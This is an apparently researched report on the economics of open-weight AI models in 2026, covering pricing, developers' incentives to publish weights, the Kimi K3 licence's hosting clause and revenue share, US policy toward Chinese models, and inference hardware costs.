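The cloud providers also have an advantage in distribution, because many large companies already buy from them. An independent host can offer a lower price or faster service, but it has to persuade these companies to take on another supplier.

Meta has no cloud business to support, and its reason for publishing the Llama models was closer to Google's reason for giving away Android. Free models weakened competitors that charge for theirs, and Meta lost little revenue because it earns its money from advertising. Training the models was still expensive, and by July 2026 Meta was charging by the token for its Muse Spark 1.1 model. This fits Lambert's doubts about how long a company will keep paying to make a complement free.

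### A closed oligopoly beside a larger open economy

In another Interconnects post from 2026, Lambert predicts that a few closed laboratories will form an oligopoly like today's cloud market. At the time he counted only Anthropic and OpenAI, and thought Google was likely to join them. His main evidence is coding assistants, which he considers the first large market where customers keep paying a substantial premium for better intelligence. He says he would pay $2,000 a month for the ones he uses. A closed developer can design the model, the software around it and the serving system to work together, while an open model has to run acceptably on everyone's equipment. Lambert expects this integration to keep closed products ahead and their margins high, and he predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each be worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion in five to ten years.

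He also expects the closed labs to release their best models later, or less freely, through their APIs. This would save computing capacity for more profitable products and make the models harder to copy. An application company that rents a closed model would then compete with products built on a better one.

Yet Lambert believes that the open-model economy will be much larger than OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Open models suit the enormous number of narrow, repetitive jobs that need only an adequate model at a low, predictable price. He thinks a typical business will pick a model that is good enough for a task and keep it, because setting up a replacement costs too much. Serving open models takes several companies, each with competitors, so prices at every stage fall towards cost, and the revenue, though large in total, is spread thinly over many firms.

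Part of his reasoning is already out of date. In *What comes next with open models*, he put the best open models 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones and expected the gap to widen. The Kimi releases later in the year narrowed the gap to a few months. If open models stay that close, fewer customers will have a reason to pay the premium that sustains the oligopoly he describes.

The claim that revenue from open models is spread thinly is also less certain than it sounds. Lambert predicts that open models will take a growing share of inference both at Amazon, Microsoft and Google and at newer companies such as Together AI and Fireworks, but he does not estimate how that inference will be divided between the two groups. If the three big clouds host most of it, the market for open models could be nearly as concentrated as the market for closed ones. The division is hard to measure, because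 a request for Kimi K3 on Foundry could be counted as Microsoft's or as Fireworks'. Data from gateways such as OpenRouter also give a poor picture of the clouds' share, since they leave out open models that companies buy directly under their existing cloud contracts.

### The closed laboratories' case for their prices

Anthropic did not sign the July letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that he had never wanted to ban open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". The closed laboratories' prices depend on the other use cases, where customers will pay much more for the best model.

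*Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (Constantin, 2026) compares Anthropic's price of $50 for a million tokens with DeepSeek's 87 cents. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (PitchBook, 2026) replies that token prices are almost useless for estimating the cost of a finished task, because an AI agent works in repeated steps and sometimes fails.

Suppose a programming job takes 100,000 output tokens, which cost $5 at Anthropic's price and about 9 cents at DeepSeek's, and a programmer then spends $20 worth of time checking the result. If the expensive model succeeds nine times in ten and the cheap one half the time, a successful job costs about $28 with the expensive model and $40 with the cheap one. If an automatic test checks the result for free instead, the cost falls to $5.56 with the expensive model and 17 cents with the cheap one. These success rates are invented,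 but the case for closed laboratories is clearly strongest where mistakes are expensive or hard to detect. Constantin found American firms dividing their work in roughly this way, using Chinese models for some of it and American laboratories' models for the parts that justify the price.

Closed laboratories also have to pay for research. Artzi notes that volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but nobody can train a large model without paying for hardware and energy. Anthropic accuses some Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If the accusation is right, Artzi writes, open models rely partly on work that the closed companies paid for. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic claims in its stock-market filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing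 the loop", meaning that its AI helps to build better AI. On this account, a laboratory that cut research to match DeepSeek's prices would soon have no better model to sell than DeepSeek does.

Needing money does not by itself let a company charge more, because customers pay for what a model is worth to them, not what it cost to train. Anthropic estimates that price cuts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra, so it evidently faces some pressure on prices. It also doesn't yet look like a high-margin oligopolist. In the third quarter it took in $17 billion, spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and customers, and made an operating loss. More than half of its revenue went on the same scarce resources that hosts of open models need, which supports the sceptics' argument about chips and clouds better than their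 argument about closed laboratories.

### Savings as well as profits

Company accounts show what sellers keep but not what their customers save, so comparing profits alone will always make the largest sellers look like the main winners. When a host earns a thin margin, an application company can pay the host less, and the shop that uses the company's product may pay less too.

In the earlier example of the $100 job, the open model kept the closed developer's price to $30 and left the application company $70. If a chip shortage doubles the cost of running the open model from $10 to $20, the closed developer can charge up to $40, and the company keeps $60. The shortage hurts the company by making open models more expensive and less effective at limiting closed developers' prices, but the company still has the largest share.

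Some businesses are clearly paying less per token. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from the corporate-card company Ramp showing that the effective price firms pay has fallen 41% since March. That may partly reflect firms moving to cheaper models. Whether chip makers and clouds gain overall depends on how much more customers buy when prices drop. Lin Qiao, chief executive of Fireworks, has said that a tenfold drop in cost leads to a hundredfold increase in use. Total spending would then grow tenfold, and the owners of the machines would share in it. If use grew only tenfold, spending would stay the same and customers would get ten times as much for their money.

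Between early January and mid-November 2026, paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, while the average price fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). In the most recent four weeks, use rose by 39% and spending hardly changed. EconoTimes' measure of price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%, dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At an elasticity of 1, total spending stops growing when prices fall. Four weeks of data from one gateway is weak evidence, but if the same thing happened across the market, most of the benefit of further price cuts would go to customers.

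Chip rents offer another test. If they fall towards the cost of new machines once supply catches up, the large owners' gains came from a temporary shortage. If rents and Nvidia's margins stay high even when processors are easy to get, the sceptics will have a much stronger case that these firms hold lasting market power. Researchers could also compare what application companies pay for tokens with what they charge customers. A software firm whose AI bill halves while its subscription price stays the same has kept the saving, unless it gives subscribers more for their money.

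## Whether a provider can serve a model without the developer's consent

Customers can count on these savings only while someone keeps publishing good models on terms that let other companies sell them. On the third view of open weights, this is uncertain because the developer pays for training, hosts collect much of the revenue, and the developer can change that arrangement with its next model.

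Alderson takes this view, and developers do have a motive to tighten their terms. Mozilla reported in July 2026 that open models accounted for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. Whether developers tighten their terms depends on what else they get from giving a model away.

### What developers get from openness

Jamison and Yu (*Competing for the Future of AI*, 2026) tried to measure how much of the reward comes immediately and how much comes later. They collected data on 95 open models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI published between July 2023 and October 2025. They counted how many developers on Hugging Face had built on each model, month by month, and recorded its price and its score on an intelligence index. They also graded each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging marks for the weights, the licence, the training data, the design, and how freely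 others could fine-tune and run it.

In their model, a developer first decides how open to be, and other companies then decide which model to build on. Openness costs the developer something, because rivals can copy what it reveals and because it gives up sales of its own. In return, more companies adopt the model now, and some of them buy other services from the developer. The developer also learns from their fine-tuning methods, data and bug reports, which improves its next model. A developer that chooses well opens up until the cost of slightly more openness equals the two benefits added together:

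marginal cost = φ × extra adoption now + ν × discounted improvement in the next model

Here φ is the immediate value to the developer of one more adopter, and ν is how much the developer values a better successor. Jamison and Yu estimate φ at 0.03, barely distinguishable from zero, and ν at 1,724, with a standard error of 209. The immediate benefits covered less than half the cost of openness. Among the four developers they examined separately, only Alibaba clearly gained from openness in the short run.

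On these estimates, developers publish weights mainly as an investment in later models, and a developer that stopped expecting a return would have little reason to continue. But Jamison and Yu make the strong assumption that every developer chose the degree of openness that suited it best, so they count any cost that present benefits don't cover as an investment in the future. In their data, a developer that published weights by misjudgement, or because a government was covering its losses, would look the same as one investing in later models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that state investment funds and subsidised computing do help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses.

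The numbers are also fragile. To calculate the cost of openness, Jamison and Yu first had to assume a value for φ. They used 2.5, about eighty times the value they later estimated. When they fed the new estimate back in and repeated the calculation, it did not converge. Their evidence that openness improves the next model comes from only 62 pairs of successive models.

The same paper found that more openness brought more adoption for most models, but the effect shrank as quality rose. According to the paper's equation, the effect reaches zero at a quality score of about 0.43, when the median model scored 0.17 and the best 0.58. Openness therefore helps most when a developer still needs to get noticed. Jamison and Yu suggest that being able to download a large, capable model is worth less to customers because few can run it themselves.

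Moonshot's history fits this pattern. Its first Kimi model was closed, and the newsletter Interconnected recounts that the company decided to publish the weights of later models because the response was so poor. Programmers in the United States then discovered Kimi, and by July 2026 the K3 release was on the front page of the New York Times. Moonshot now has less need for publicity and, as it prepares for a stock-market listing, more need for revenue.

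Openness can also make it easier for customers to leave. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, use a two-period theoretical model to work out how a developer should respond. At first, only one developer offers an AI model. It sets a fee for each use and decides how much to publish. An application company adapts the AI model for its own users and gets better at working with it. Then a rival developer arrives. Some of what the first developer published, such as tools and configurations, also helps the company adapt the rival's model, but its experience with the first model still gives it a reason to stay.

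If that experience is worth little, the company will leave anyway, so the developer publishes everything to encourage use and charges a high fee while it can. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest. If experience is worth more, the developer can keep the company while still charging a high fee by publishing less, which makes the rival's model harder to adopt (Defend). If experience is worth a great deal, the developer does better with a low fee (Dominate). The company then gains so much experience early on that it stays, even though the developer publishes more than it would under Defend.

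A developer may therefore become less open even if its costs don't rise, because its customers have become worth keeping. Forcing it to stay open can backfire. A developer following the low-fee strategy would expect to lose its customer if it had to publish everything, so it would raise the fee at once. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early harm from the higher fee outweighs the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the application company can carry its experience over to another model.

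This theory includes no independent hosts, and in it the developer collects its fee no matter how much it publishes. In practice, a developer that publishes under the MIT licence cannot charge for use on other companies' machines. Kimi K3's hosting clause gives Moonshot a way to charge for this use. The theory's closest match to this arrangement is Harvest.

### Models withheld and models released

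Meta published its Llama weights through 2025, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark only in its own applications and through an API, as Xu and colleagues note. On 10 August it released an open-weight model again and promised more. In September Krikorian wrote in Mozilla's report that "a major US lab returned to open weights" during the previous six weeks. He did not name the lab, but the timing suggests he meant Meta.

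Meta's return has not given hosts a rival to the best Chinese models. In its December announcement of Ergo, Amazon (2026) reported that Meta's Muse Spark Open solved 57% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a programming test that Amazon ran itself. Ergo solved 74%, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 78%.

Alibaba has also alternated between releasing and withholding weights. In August it published the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. In mid-November it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so a model available only there brings in hosting revenue and introduces customers to its other services.

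New developers have meanwhile started publishing open weights. Reflection AI, an American startup in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Amazon followed with Ergo. So open weights are not disappearing, as Alderson feared they might, but a host cannot count on being able to serve any one developer's next model.

### Licence terms from MIT to Mistral

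The licence determines what a host may do with a published model. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for V4 Pro, lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice with it. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, adds a patent licence and requires anyone who changes a file to mark the change. Under either licence, a host of any size can sell the model without contacting the developer.

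Other developers set conditions for large companies. Meta applied Llama 2's limit of 700 million monthly users only at the time of release, so a company that grew past it later could keep using the model. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, prominently display the name "Kimi K2". *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in the public licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, still classes these terms as permissive.

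Mistral's terms for Devstral 2, a programming model from December 2025, are much stricter. As quoted by Willison (2026) in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, they give no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month, or to anyone who works for it. The same restriction covers versions of the model that other people have modified. A large bank could not run Devstral 2 even on its own machines. Mistral released the smaller version under Apache 2.0, so it evidently chooses its terms model by model.

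Chinese developers have taken different approaches to licensing. 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* finds that Tencent and StepFun use plain Apache 2.0 for recent models, while MiniMax requires commercial users above a certain revenue to get written permission. Alibaba's new Qwen licence requires large hosting businesses to get a separate commercial licence, as well as large sellers of "AI work assistants", which include coding tools and office software. This matters to startups because application companies, and not only hosts, may have to pay a fee.

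Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. Under that licence, a hosting business whose group takes in more than $10 billion over 12 months must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. 华尔街见闻 interprets the clause as a safety measure aimed at global cloud providers rather than a way to raise money, because so few companies are that large.

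Amazon also wrote its own licence for Ergo. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes the licence as more generous than its name suggests, but not open source, because it attaches conditions to some uses.

| Licence | Who needs the developer's permission to host | Main condition for others |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Nobody | Keep the copyright notice |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss) | Nobody | Keep notices and mark changed files |
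| Kimi K2 | Nobody | Very large products must display the model's name |
| Llama 2 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | Do not use the output to improve rival language models |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosting businesses with over $10 billion in revenue in 12 months | None based on size |
| Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months | Very large products must display the model's name |
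| Devstral 2 | Any company with over $20 million in revenue in a month | None based on size |

### The Kimi K3 licence

The licence on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* begins much like the MIT licence. It lets anyone use, change, fine-tune and sell the model without paying a fee, provided they keep the notices and obey the law.

The hosting clause first defines "Model as a Service" as giving a third party access to a language model, to run or fine-tune it, in a way that lets the third party "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". An ordinary API meets this definition because customers can send it whatever prompts they like. The definition excludes finished products in which the model works only inside particular features, and companies that only pass requests on to a model that someone else hosts.

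A company in this business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, whether or not that revenue comes from Kimi. It must sign before using K3, or any model derived from K3, "for any commercial purpose", so a host cannot avoid this requirement by fine-tuning the model first. Read literally, the clause also covers a hosting company that wants to put K3 inside its own finished product.

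Moonshot then repeats the branding rule from Kimi K2, with the same thresholds and the new model's name. The hosting clause and the branding rule both exempt internal use, meaning use that gives no third party access to the model, its output or its abilities. They also exempt anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or "certified inference partners".

The licence does not define a certified partner. It sets no price for the separate agreement and no deadline for Moonshot to answer a request. It also does not require Moonshot to treat similar hosts alike, so Moonshot could sign with one host and refuse its competitor. But the licence has no expiry date and no clause that lets Moonshot change the terms for K3 later, so companies below the threshold can make plans based on the current terms.

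### How the clause applies to four companies

A large cloud company such as Microsoft is far above the threshold and already sells access to many models, so it needs an agreement before it can run K3 for its customers. Microsoft may not need one to offer K3 through Foundry, where Fireworks runs the model. It could argue that it only passes requests on, and if Fireworks is a certified partner, the second exemption applies even if that argument fails. This would explain how Azure customers could buy K3 in July even though Microsoft was still negotiating over hosting it in late August.

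A small host with revenue of $15 million a year can serve K3 without asking anyone. It can also afford to buy or rent the hardware, although one user on the discussion page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* argued that no company below the threshold could run the model because the machines cost about $1 million. But the host can't grow very much before it needs Moonshot's agreement. Answering one customer's email in the earlier example would cost 4.5 cents at K3's prices, so a host would reach $20 million in a year by answering about 1.2 million emails a day. That is about 13 billion tokens a day, or a little over 0.1% of what OpenRouter reported handling daily in August. The host would then have to negotiate with Moonshot from a weak position, because its customers would already rely on the model.

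Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and expects nearly every company that resells models to exceed it. A small host that belongs to a larger group exceeds it from the start, because its affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold.

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes requests to other companies' machines, so it falls outside the definition. Its sale to Stripe does not change this, even though Stripe's revenue is far above $20 million. But if OpenRouter began running K3 on its own machines to save on hosts' fees, it would need an agreement immediately.

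The last of the four is a legal-software startup such as Harvey, which built its own model on K3. If lawyers use the model only inside features for reviewing contracts or searching case law, the startup is not in the hosting business and owes Moonshot nothing, even if it runs the model itself. Its position would be less certain if it gave law firms an API or let them fine-tune the model on their own files, because the firms would control the inputs or the training data. Once the product earned more than $20 million a month, the startup would have to display "Kimi K3" on the screen, unless it used the model through a certified partner. A company that does not want to advertise its supplier therefore has a reason to choose a host that has signed with Moonshot.

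Most startups and small businesses can still use K3 and build products on it without Moonshot's consent. The hosts, whose competition was supposed to keep the price down, have lost that freedom.

### A share of up to 30%

Reuters reported on 26 August 2026 that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting K3 (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). According to people familiar with the talks, Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the three clouds, in line with the terms it had outlined to other major customers. It had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. Chinasoft International, a Chinese technology services company, announced a revenue-sharing deal in July but did not disclose the split.

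At K3's list price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50 and leave the host $10.50. Moonshot would receive 90 cents of the $3 price per million input tokens. The host would have to charge $21.43 per million output tokens to keep $15.

Moonshot's share comes out of revenue, not profit, so it can exceed a host's entire profit. If a host spends $11 to generate a million output tokens and sells them for $15, paying Moonshot 30% turns a $4 profit into a 50-cent loss. The fee also limits how far competition can push prices down. In the earlier example of free entry, the host that spends 60 cents on a million tokens would have to charge about 86 cents to cover its cost after giving up 30% of each sale. Moonshot's own API pays no such fee, so a host would have to be far more efficient to undercut it.

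The clouds and Moonshot had not settled how to divide the money, what data Moonshot could see, or how anyone would check the number of tokens sold. Moonshot can't verify its share without usage records, but the clouds have promised to protect their customers' data. 华尔街见闻 adds that large customers often buy AI as part of an annual contract with discounts and reserved capacity. If K3 is one item in a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, the cloud and Moonshot have to agree on how much of that money K3 earned.

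Moonshot has a reasonable case for asking, since it paid to create the model and, before K3, earned nothing when others sold access to its models. It also lacks the computing capacity to meet demand itself, so it needs hosts, and they need a model to sell. Some customers would never send sensitive data to a company in China but will use the same model on an American host's machines. Another user on the discussion page thought it natural to charge very large companies that could make a lot of money from the model.

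The fee could also encourage developers to keep releasing open models. 华尔街见闻 calculates that if outside clouds sold $1 billion of K3 services in a year, a 20% share would bring Moonshot $200 million and a 30% share $300 million, without Moonshot having to pay for the machines. In Jamison and Yu's equation, this income raises the immediate reward for openness, which they found too small to explain why developers publish at all. A developer that earns money from hosts has less reason to follow Alibaba's example with Qwen4-Max.

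How much Moonshot can charge depends on the alternatives. 华尔街见闻 regards 30% as the most a developer can ask while its model is ahead, and expects the figure to fall if DeepSeek or Tencent matches K3 under a freer licence. Hosts can already offer DeepSeek V4 Pro without paying DeepSeek. However, Reuters reports that Alibaba is also seeking revenue-sharing deals. If the developers of all the best open models did the same, a host could not get better terms by switching to another of those models.

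### What hosts charge for K3

If the clause weakens competition between hosts, their prices should be closer together than they would be for a model anyone can sell. Willison found that most of the first seven hosts charged Moonshot's own price for K3. A month later, more than ten companies were selling the model, and the pattern had hardly changed. 华尔街见闻 reported that Together AI and Modal charged about the same as Moonshot, while DigitalOcean and a few others charged slightly less.

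Hosts pay different amounts for their processors and run them with different software, so one would expect their prices to differ. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* found that they do for open models in general. The K3 prices look more like the prices for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic apparently set for every cloud.

There is no evidence that Moonshot dictates prices to its partners, and the small discounts at DigitalOcean suggest that at least some hosts set their own. A percentage fee could still keep prices up, since a host that hands over 30% has less room for a discount. Hosts may also have copied Moonshot's price because it was the obvious starting point, or because processors were so scarce that they could sell all their capacity at $15. Moonshot also worked closely with several hosts on the launch. Together AI announced a strategic partnership that also covers future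 open-weight Kimi models, and it may not want to put that at risk by undercutting its supplier.

A better test would compare K3 with a model of similar size under the MIT licence, over the same months and at the same hosts. DeepSeek created an opportunity for this on 16 August, when it raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Mozilla records this as the first such increase for an open model. Because V4 Pro has an MIT licence, any host that could still serve it at the old price was free to do so and take DeepSeek's customers. A host paying Moonshot a share of its revenue would have less room to do this, and Moonshot could refuse to renew the agreement.

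### What governments can stop

Even with Moonshot's consent, an American host may have to stop serving the model if the US government forbids it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that in July 2026 officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. US officials accuse the company of using Anthropic's Fable model to help create K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation and attributes it to changes in the model's architecture.

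The Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. American companies need a licence to export to companies on the list. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on it, and anyone can still download its models. This suggests that a listing would not cut off American access to a laboratory's technology, contrary to the prediction in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*.

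Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated banning Chinese models and decided against it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither banned the models from the commercial market nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was working on narrower measures. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and several others, as well as models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Neither bill had become law.

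These measures would affect application companies more than hosts. A startup that sold a product built on Kimi to a federal agency would have to replace the model, even if it rented the model from an American host. Zhou expects some companies that serve agencies, defence contractors or regulated industries to use fewer Chinese models before any law passes.

The House Homeland Security Committee's report, published in November after a seven-month investigation, compares Chinese models with the cheap Huawei equipment that small American phone companies bought for years. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committee wants the government to help build an American alternative and to find out where Chinese models are in use. Finding them is difficult because companies can modify and rename models they download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce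 the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

Moonshot's hosting clause may have given the US government a legal basis for stopping providers from serving the company's models. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. Interconnected points out that a contract is different. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, paying it a share of revenue would plainly be doing business with it. The Commerce Department can also block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and a host with a signed agreement could hardly deny that it was transacting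 with one.

A sanction could shut out every large American host of K3, because the licence requires them to have an agreement and the sanction would make one illegal. A host of DeepSeek V4 Pro would be in a much stronger position, because it has no contract with DeepSeek to end. The same is true of a small host of K3 below the threshold and a company that runs the model only for its own staff, although a broader ban could still reach them.

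The Chinese government could also interfere. According to the House committee's report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. That would not remove K3 from the machines it already runs on, but American hosts would have to find a newer model elsewhere. In Amazon's own tests, even Ergo usually ranked below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

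## Whether inference providers can make money

A host that is legally allowed to serve a model still has to sell its tokens for more than its machines cost. A rented processor costs the same per hour whether it produces one token or a million, so a host's profit depends on how many tokens each machine can produce and how many of those the host can sell.

### How hardware produces tokens

Most hosts run models on GPUs, which generate each token by fetching weights from memory and calculating with them. When a GPU serves one customer at a time, fetching takes much longer than calculating, so most of its circuits sit idle. Hosts therefore process many requests together, a practice called batching. The GPU fetches each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch that needs it, so producing the next token for fifty customers may take only slightly longer than producing it for one.

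Larger batches make each customer wait longer, so a host has to choose between cheap tokens and fast answers. Memory also limits batch size, because the GPU has to hold both the model's weights and a working record of every conversation in progress. This record grows with the text. Older software reserved one large block of memory per conversation and left much of it empty. The free serving program vLLM assigns memory in small blocks as a conversation grows, which lets the same GPU produce two to four times as many tokens, according to *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital.

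Another free program, SGLang, specialises in caching text that many requests share. In its developers' tests, this raised output up to 6.4-fold when requests shared a lot of text.

Hosts can also store each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 halves the memory a model needs and the time it takes to fetch the weights, but too much rounding makes the answers worse. Kimi K3's weights already average about 4.5 bits each, so Moonshot has evidently done most of the compression, and hosts can save little more this way.

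With speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each correct guess saves a pass through the large model.

A mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only a small part of its weights for each token, but the host must keep all of them in memory because the next token may use any of them. Batching requests saves little until the host has heavy traffic, because when there are few requests, they often use different weights, and the GPU then fetches those weights for a single token.

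### The cost of a million tokens

A host can work out its hardware cost with one formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full use × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a machine's possible output that customers pay for. Suppose a host rents eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, and together they can produce 5,000 tokens a second. The host pays $24 an hour and can produce up to 18 million tokens in that time. Each million sold costs it $1.33 if it sells them all, but $4.44 if it sells only 30% of them.

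| Illustrative case | Hardware cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| All output sold | $1.33 |
| 30% sold | $4.44 |
| 30% sold, rent 60% higher | $7.11 |
| 30% sold, twice the speed | $2.22 |

These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real hosts. A host that charges $2 per million tokens has to sell 67% of its output to pay the rent, or 95% if it also gives the developer 30% of its revenue. Staff and software are extra costs.

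Selling that much is difficult because office workers send most of their requests during the day, and a host needs spare machines for the busiest hour. Each model it offers also needs its own memory, even if hardly anyone uses that model. Hosts can fill quiet times with batch jobs, which customers submit without needing an immediate answer. Together AI's *Polymorphic Inference* page lists batch jobs among its products. Together also sells reserved capacity and rents out whole machines. A customer that rents a machine by the hour pays even when the machine is idle, which moves the risk of low utilisation from the host to the customer.

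Fireworks can also serve many customers' customised models from the same machine. It does this with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a small set of adjustments beside them, so the base model can be loaded once and shared. Sacra, a research firm that analyses private companies, considers this important to Fireworks' business because it lowers the computing cost of each version. A company that self-hosts a single version cannot share the machine this way.

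Hosts don't publish their utilisation, so outsiders can't use the formula to calculate their real costs, but they can estimate revenue per token. Fireworks AI's *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*, from July 2026, reports more than $1 billion in annualised revenue (its recent rate of sales extended over a year) and more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is about 7 cents of revenue per million tokens.

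Writing the cached email in the earlier example with K3.1 Pro would cost about $1.42 per million tokens, twenty times as much. Most of Fireworks' volume must therefore come from much smaller models, cached input or heavily discounted contracts. At 7 cents per million tokens, a provider would have to sell 350 million tokens an hour from the eight GPUs in the example to cover their rent, about 19 times their assumed maximum. A small model could plausibly reach that if most of the tokens were input, which takes less computation than output.

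### What Kimi K3 needs

The largest open models don't fit on many of the machines that hosts already own. A standard server holds eight GPUs. Spheron's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPU Explained* (2026), a page from a company that rents out GPUs, lists 141 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's H200 and 288 for the newer B300. Eight H200s hold 1.13 terabytes, too little for K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. Eight B300s hold 2.3 terabytes, which leaves about 0.74 terabytes for customers' conversations. A host with older machines can split K3 across two of them, but the two machines then have to exchange data constantly over a slower connection.

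K3 also shows how much batching matters. Spheron lists a memory speed of 8 terabytes a second for the GB300, a close relative of the B300. K3 uses about 58 gigabytes of weights for each token, and eight of these GPUs could fetch that amount at most 1,100 times a second, which would limit a single customer to 1,100 tokens a second. A batch of 1,000 requests would need nearly all the weights at every step, and the GPUs could fetch those only 41 times a second. But each step would produce 1,000 tokens, so total output could reach 41,000 tokens a second, 37 times as much.

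Real machines fall well short of both ceilings because they also have to read customers' conversations and pass data among the GPUs. Even so, a host serving a thousand customers at once can produce K3's tokens far more cheaply than a host serving three.

At K3's list price, though, a host can break even with most of its machine's capacity unused. At $15 per million output tokens, it needs to sell 1.6 million tokens an hour, or about 440 a second, to cover rent of $24 an hour. That takes around a dozen customers at 40 tokens a second each, day and night. This estimate leaves out both the cost of processing input and the income from it. B300s may well cost more than $3 an hour each, but at twice the rent the host would need only about two dozen customers.

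So a newcomer's main difficulty with K3 is getting machines during a shortage and finding enough customers to keep the machines busy through the night. If many hosts could do both, competition could lower the price considerably.

### Chips built for speed

Groq and Cerebras use different hardware to reduce the time spent fetching data. A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips beside the processor. Groq's language processing unit (LPU) keeps the weights in memory on the chip. Spheron puts the memory speed of the latest version at 150 terabytes a second, almost 19 times that of a GB300.

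On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so each LPU has only 500 megabytes of it, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Groq raises $650M to grow its cloud platform*. A rack of 256 LPUs holds 128 gigabytes, and K3's weights alone would fill more than twelve racks. Nvidia, which now sells the chip, pairs it with GPUs. The GPUs calculate which parts of the earlier text matter for the next token, and the LPUs run the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's knowledge.

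Inference can be very fast. *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens a second in a test of Google's Gemma 4 31B. That model has about one-ninetieth as many parameters as K3.

Cerebras makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer and keeps model weights in on-chip memory. In 2025 the coding-tool company Kilo compared hosts in *Who makes money from open-source AI models?* and found that Cerebras charged more than other hosts but was sometimes ten times as fast as the cheapest. For one Qwen model, Cerebras accepted only half as much text as its competitors, probably because its fast memory is scarce.

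Speed is worth paying for when a programmer is waiting or an AI agent has to complete dozens of steps in a row, but it is worth much less for sorting a million old invoices overnight.

### What happened to Groq

Groq started in 2016 as a chip company and became one of Nvidia's best-known challengers. According to Fortune (2024), a viral moment in February 2024 set up Groq's next funding round, in which investors put in $640 million at a $2.8 billion valuation. Groq sold tokens through its own cloud and also sold whole racks of its chips. Sacra reports that Aramco Digital in Saudi Arabia ordered hundreds of racks. In September 2025 Groq announced another $750 million in funding and said more than two million developers used its service.

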